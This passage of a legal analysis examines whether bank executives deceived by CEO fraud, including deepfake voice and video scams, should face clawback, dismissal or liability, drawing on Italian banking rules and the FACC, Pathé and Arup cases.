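The Bank of Italy's Circular 285 requires banks to be able to reduce unpaid bonuses and recover paid ones (clawback). Large banks must defer at least 40 per cent of senior staff's variable pay, generally for four years or more. If a finance director at a large bank earned a €200,000 bonus, for example, the bank would hold back at least €80,000 and could cancel that amount without having to recover money already paid.

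Clawback must cover at least those who caused a significant loss by breaking the law, the bank's articles or its code of conduct, and those who harmed the bank through fraud or gross negligence. Gross negligence means carelessness so extreme that it is hard to excuse. A deceived executive who broke no rule would therefore probably keep the bonus unless failing to check was grossly negligent. Non-executive directors normally receive no incentive pay, so a chairman would have little to lose to clawback, except perhaps deferred pay from an earlier executive post.

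Article 26 of Italy's Consolidated Banking Act and a 2020 ministerial decree also require banks to make sure that their directors are suitable. In larger banks the rules also cover the chief financial officer. Suitability includes honesty, competence and sound conduct, and the bank must reassess it when important new facts emerge. For a large group such as Intesa, the European Central Bank also reviews directors and can remove those who no longer meet the requirements. Being deceived is not evidence of dishonesty. It may raise doubts about an executive's competence, but one mistake in a long career would not necessarily make someone unsuitable.

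### What a resignation changes

A resignation does not end a director's liability. Article 2393 gives the company five years to sue, counted from the day the director leaves. For a director who left on 12 March 2026, that period runs until March 2031. The company can give up or settle its claim only if the shareholders expressly approve, so a private promise from the chief executive would not bind the bank. No outlet has reported a vote to give up any claim against Molesini.

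An employee who resigns can still be sued for damages, normally for ten years. The bank also keeps the right to claw back a senior employee's bonus after they leave, because Circular 285 requires banks to retain that right for at least five years after payment. A director who resigns gives up the compensation that Article 2383 offers for removal without just cause.

The bank has no reason to reassess the suitability of a director who has left. But if that person later joined another bank's board, the new bank and its supervisor would have to assess their suitability again, and could ask about the fraud.

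### FACC, Pathé and Arup

At FACC the fraudsters deceived an employee two levels below the board. According to the judgment of Austria's supreme court, the Oberster Gerichtshof (2021), a team leader in accounts received an email in December 2015 that appeared to come from the chief executive, Walter Stephan. The sender described a secret takeover and told her not to discuss it with colleagues or phone Stephan. A man calling himself Professor Nürnberger then rang her, and after 92 emails she had sent about €54 million. She noticed odd addresses behind the sender's name, but the fraudsters had made them look like the financial regulator's and talked her out of her doubts.

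FACC's rules required two employees to approve each transfer with separate bank cards, but the team leader kept all the cards in a folder with their PIN codes. Her manager knew this, but the managing directors did not.

FACC fired its finance chief, Minfen Gu, in February 2016 and its chief executive, Stephan, in May, according to Reuters' *Austrian court rejects FACC lawsuit against ex-CEO in cyber fraud case*. It sued them for €10 million and later raised its claim against Stephan to about €41.9 million. A court in Ried rejected the original claim against Stephan in 2019, and an appeal court agreed in 2020. Austria's Supreme Court refused to hear a further appeal in 2021 because the lower courts had reasonably applied settled law. The lower courts still had to rule on the increase, but it rested on the same accusations.

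The judges reasoned that a managing director is not liable for a bad result unless he was at fault. They found that Stephan could rely on Gu's reports that two people approved each payment, because he had no concrete reason to doubt them. The judges also rejected the argument that the fraud was foreseeable. Gu had recognised and reported four crude emails that autumn, but nothing showed that such an elaborate method was already known in German-speaking countries.

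The judgment contrasts this case with an earlier one, in which the same court held a managing director liable after a bookkeeper stole from the company. He had received serious complaints about her work and knew she was making transfers alone, yet he let it continue.

The position of FACC's finance chief, Gu, is less clear. Reuters reported in 2019 that a court had dismissed the case against her, but the 2021 judgment refers to a claim against her that was still pending abroad. No outcome is known. The Austrian law firm CERHA HEMPEL's *Directors' liability on the occasion of fake president fraud* notes that the foreign court would have to decide whether the precautions in her department were adequate. That question is closer to what a bank's finance director would face than anything the Austrian courts decided about Stephan.

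Pathé's Dutch business resembles Fideuram much more closely. In March 2018 fraudsters posed as the chief executive of its French parent and emailed the Dutch chief executive, Dertje Meijer, about a secret acquisition in Dubai. She consulted her finance director, Edwin Slutter. DutchNews.nl's *Internet con men ripped off Pathe NL for €19m in sophisticated fraud* (2018) reports that she forwarded him one early message with the comment "strange don't you think?" The company sent €19,244,304 in less than three weeks.

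The two had other warnings. Meijer asked for a phone call and received an email refusing one, according to von Sychowski (2018) in *Details of Pathé Nederland’s €19.2M Loss to “CEO-fraud” Revealed*. Slutter answered that he had never experienced anything like it. The fraud came to light when the Paris head office asked why the Dutch company was drawing so much money from the group's shared funds.

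Pathé suspended and then dismissed both executives, although outside investigators found no sign that either had known about the fraud. Slutter went to court in Amsterdam, where the judge thought Pathé had overstated its accusation that he ignored warnings and annulled his dismissal, as Security Management's *CEO-fraude kostte Pathé 19 miljoen euro* reports. But the judge also ended his contract from 1 December. Until then Pathé owed him his salary of €13,503 a month, or about €108,000 for eight months. Meijer's case was still pending in November 2018, and its outcome is not known.

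The 2024 video-call fraud in Hong Kong, which targeted the British engineering firm Arup, was the only one of the three that involved AI. The South China Morning Post, citing the police, reports that the employee made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million to five accounts. Fortune (2024) reports that the call included deepfakes of the finance chief and other staff. ENR's *Engineer Arup Is Identified as Deepfake Phishing Scheme Victim* reports that Arup declined to confirm the sum.

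Andy Lee stepped down as chair of Arup's East Asia business soon after the deepfake fraud against the company. He had held the post for only a year. Computing's *Deepfake fraud costs engineering giant Arup £20m* calls the timing interesting but gives no evidence that the fraud caused his departure. No court decision about anyone's responsibility at Arup has come to light, nor has any report that the company dismissed the employee who made the transfers.

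| | FACC | Pathé Netherlands | Arup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of the fraud | December 2015 | March 2018 | January 2024 |
| Sum sent | About €54 million | €19.2 million | HK$200 million (about $25 million) |
| Person deceived | Accounts team leader | Chief executive and finance director | Finance employee |
| Who left | Finance chief fired; chief executive dismissed | Chief executive and finance director dismissed | East Asia chair stepped down, with no proven link |
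| Court decision | No liability for the chief executive; outcome for the finance chief unknown | Finance director's dismissal annulled, but contract ended with back pay; outcome for the chief executive unknown | None known |
| AI reported | No | No | Yes, fake video and voices |

A company can recover some of the lost money long after the executives involved have left. In March 2025, nearly nine years after dismissing its chief executive, FACC received €10.8 million that Chinese authorities had frozen, according to its *Fake President Incident*.

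### The argument for responsibility

The main reason to hold a deceived executive responsible is that checking payments is part of the job. The 2017 Italian ruling limits the protection for business decisions when checks are missing, and a call to a known number takes only a few minutes. The chairman of Fideuram might reply that he did check, through the lawyer's call and the signed documents. That is a fair point about his good faith, but a careful banker would seek confirmation from someone not involved in the request.

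The size of the loss is less relevant to an executive's responsibility than it may seem. Austria's highest court held in the FACC case that liability does not depend on how much the fraudsters obtained. Otherwise, blame would depend on how much the thieves took rather than on how careful the executive had been.

But the amount affects how much checking is reasonable before a payment. Suppose an executive thinks there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that a request is false. On a payment of €5,000, the expected loss is €5, which may not justify a phone call. On €95 million, it is €95,000, which easily justifies one. The executive knew the sum before paying, so taking it into account is not hindsight.

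An unusual channel, such as the unfamiliar WhatsApp number at Fideuram, is a third reason to expect a check. A new number does not prove fraud, because many executives use WhatsApp for work and change phones. The Amsterdam judge's view of the Pathé case also suggests that courts will not treat every odd detail as a warning that only a reckless person could miss. Still, an executive can check a new number by calling the old one.

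### The argument against

Executives can argue that professional fraudsters design their deceptions to overcome ordinary care. The Pathé judge accepted that a skilled gang had won the trust of the people it targeted. Anyone who reads the messages afterwards knows they are false, so the warning signs look more obvious than they were at the time. A court has to put itself in the executive's position on the day of the payment.

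But other people in a similar position have seen through such deceptions. When fraudsters imitated the Italian defence minister in 2025, many of their targets were immediately suspicious, according to the AI Incident Database. ANSA's *Moratti, Menarini, Beretta victims of Crosetto scam* (2025) reports that only one of the three who complained to prosecutors had paid. The comparison is imperfect, because a minister asking a businessman for ransom money is much stranger than a parent company asking its subsidiary to help with an acquisition.

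A subsidiary's executives may also argue that they were following the parent's instructions. This is natural in a banking group, and refusing a real request from the owner could damage a career. But Italian law treats the subsidiary as a separate company whose directors have their own duties. Morace (2025) writes that even a real authorisation from the shareholders does not by itself excuse the directors who carry out the act. A forged instruction cannot protect them more than a real one, though a court would consider their honest belief in it when assessing fault.

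The third defence is that a well-run bank should be able to survive the deception of one person, and that it is unfair to blame that person for controls somebody else neglected. This defence has considerable merit. Italian law makes the chief executive responsible for setting up an adequate organisation and the board responsible for assessing it. The Austrian law firm DORDA (2021) argues that ordinary internal controls usually do not stop this type of fraud, so companies need additional measures.

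The strength of this defence depends on whether the executive followed the controls. If the bank had no rule about confirming such requests, much of the responsibility lies with those who should have written one. If there was a rule and an executive told staff to ignore it, the failure came more from the executive's power to override the controls than from the controls themselves. It is not known which applied at Fideuram.

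Blaming people who were deceived can also make employees slower to report suspicious payments, because they may fear losing their jobs. In these frauds, a day's delay can cost millions. A bank can reduce this risk by being more lenient with people who report quickly, and it can still remove someone from control of payments after a serious lapse.

### The chairman and the finance director

A non-executive chairman who tells the treasury to send money abroad after receiving a false request probably lacks the authority to make that decision. The protection for business decisions covers choices within a director's powers, so a court might first ask why he was arranging payments at all. Any emergency powers would help him only if he had used them properly. Long experience in banking would also count against him under Article 2392, which measures diligence partly by the director's own skills.

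In the chairman's favour, he gained nothing, believed he was helping the group, and may have had no training in this kind of fraud. He could also argue that he only passed on a request and expected the treasury to make its normal checks. That argument would be weaker if he had insisted on secrecy or speed, because either would have made those checks less likely.

The finance director's case is almost the reverse, because the payments were within his job and he could not say that somebody else was responsible for checking them. He had better reason to believe the story, since the order came from the real chairman, but he also knew more about recognising unusual payments.

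His best defence would be that he followed the bank's procedures and had no authority to refuse. That defence would be much weaker if the rules required approval from someone else, or if he signed in two capacities. An experienced finance director should also have asked how Fideuram would get its money back and how the payments would appear in its accounts, since those questions arise even in a genuine deal.

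The legal consequences could therefore differ even if a court found the chairman and the finance director equally careless. Shareholders could remove the chairman in a day, but dismissing the finance director without notice would require just cause. The Pathé ruling shows that a company can lose on that point and still end the contract. The ruling is Dutch and does not bind an Italian judge, but Italian law makes a similar distinction between just cause and an ordinary justified dismissal.

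The FACC ruling would help neither of them much, because Stephan never spoke to the fraudsters or approved a payment. Similar reasoning would most help directors who knew nothing about the transfers and had received credible reports that the payment controls worked.

### Should a cloned voice change the standard?

An executive who pays after hearing a clone of a voice he knows has been less careless than one who pays based on a text message alone.

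That difference matters most where the legal outcome depends on how serious the fault was. It could spare an executive a finding of gross negligence, and therefore clawback, or lead a judge to decide that dismissal without notice was too harsh. It would matter less in a claim for damages against a director, where ordinary negligence is enough.

The legal standard is what a diligent person in that role would do, and diligent people change their habits when a familiar test stops working. The existence of voice clones therefore does not by itself justify expecting less care from executives. In the FACC case, the judges gave weight to the lack of proof that the method was known in the region in 2015. An Italian banker would have struggled to make the same argument about voice cloning in February 2026, two years after the Arup fraud and one year after the false minister's calls made national news.

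Voice cloning has also removed a useful warning sign. The fraudsters at Pathé refused to speak to Meijer by phone, and those at FACC told the team leader not to call Stephan, which gave the victims a reason for suspicion. A fraudster with a voice clone can agree to talk, so an executive can no longer be reassured by the other person's willingness to do so.

It is reasonable to hold executives to the same standard as before but change what satisfies it. Recognising the voice on an incoming call should no longer count as checking a large payment, but calling back on a known number should. An executive who called back and was still deceived would have a very good defence.

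The bank's own conduct should count too. An executive can read about voice clones in the newspaper and still not realise that a routine call from a lawyer might use one. If the bank had warned him and given him a simple way to confirm requests, he would have little excuse for not using it, but putting the whole loss on him would be harder to justify if the bank had done neither.
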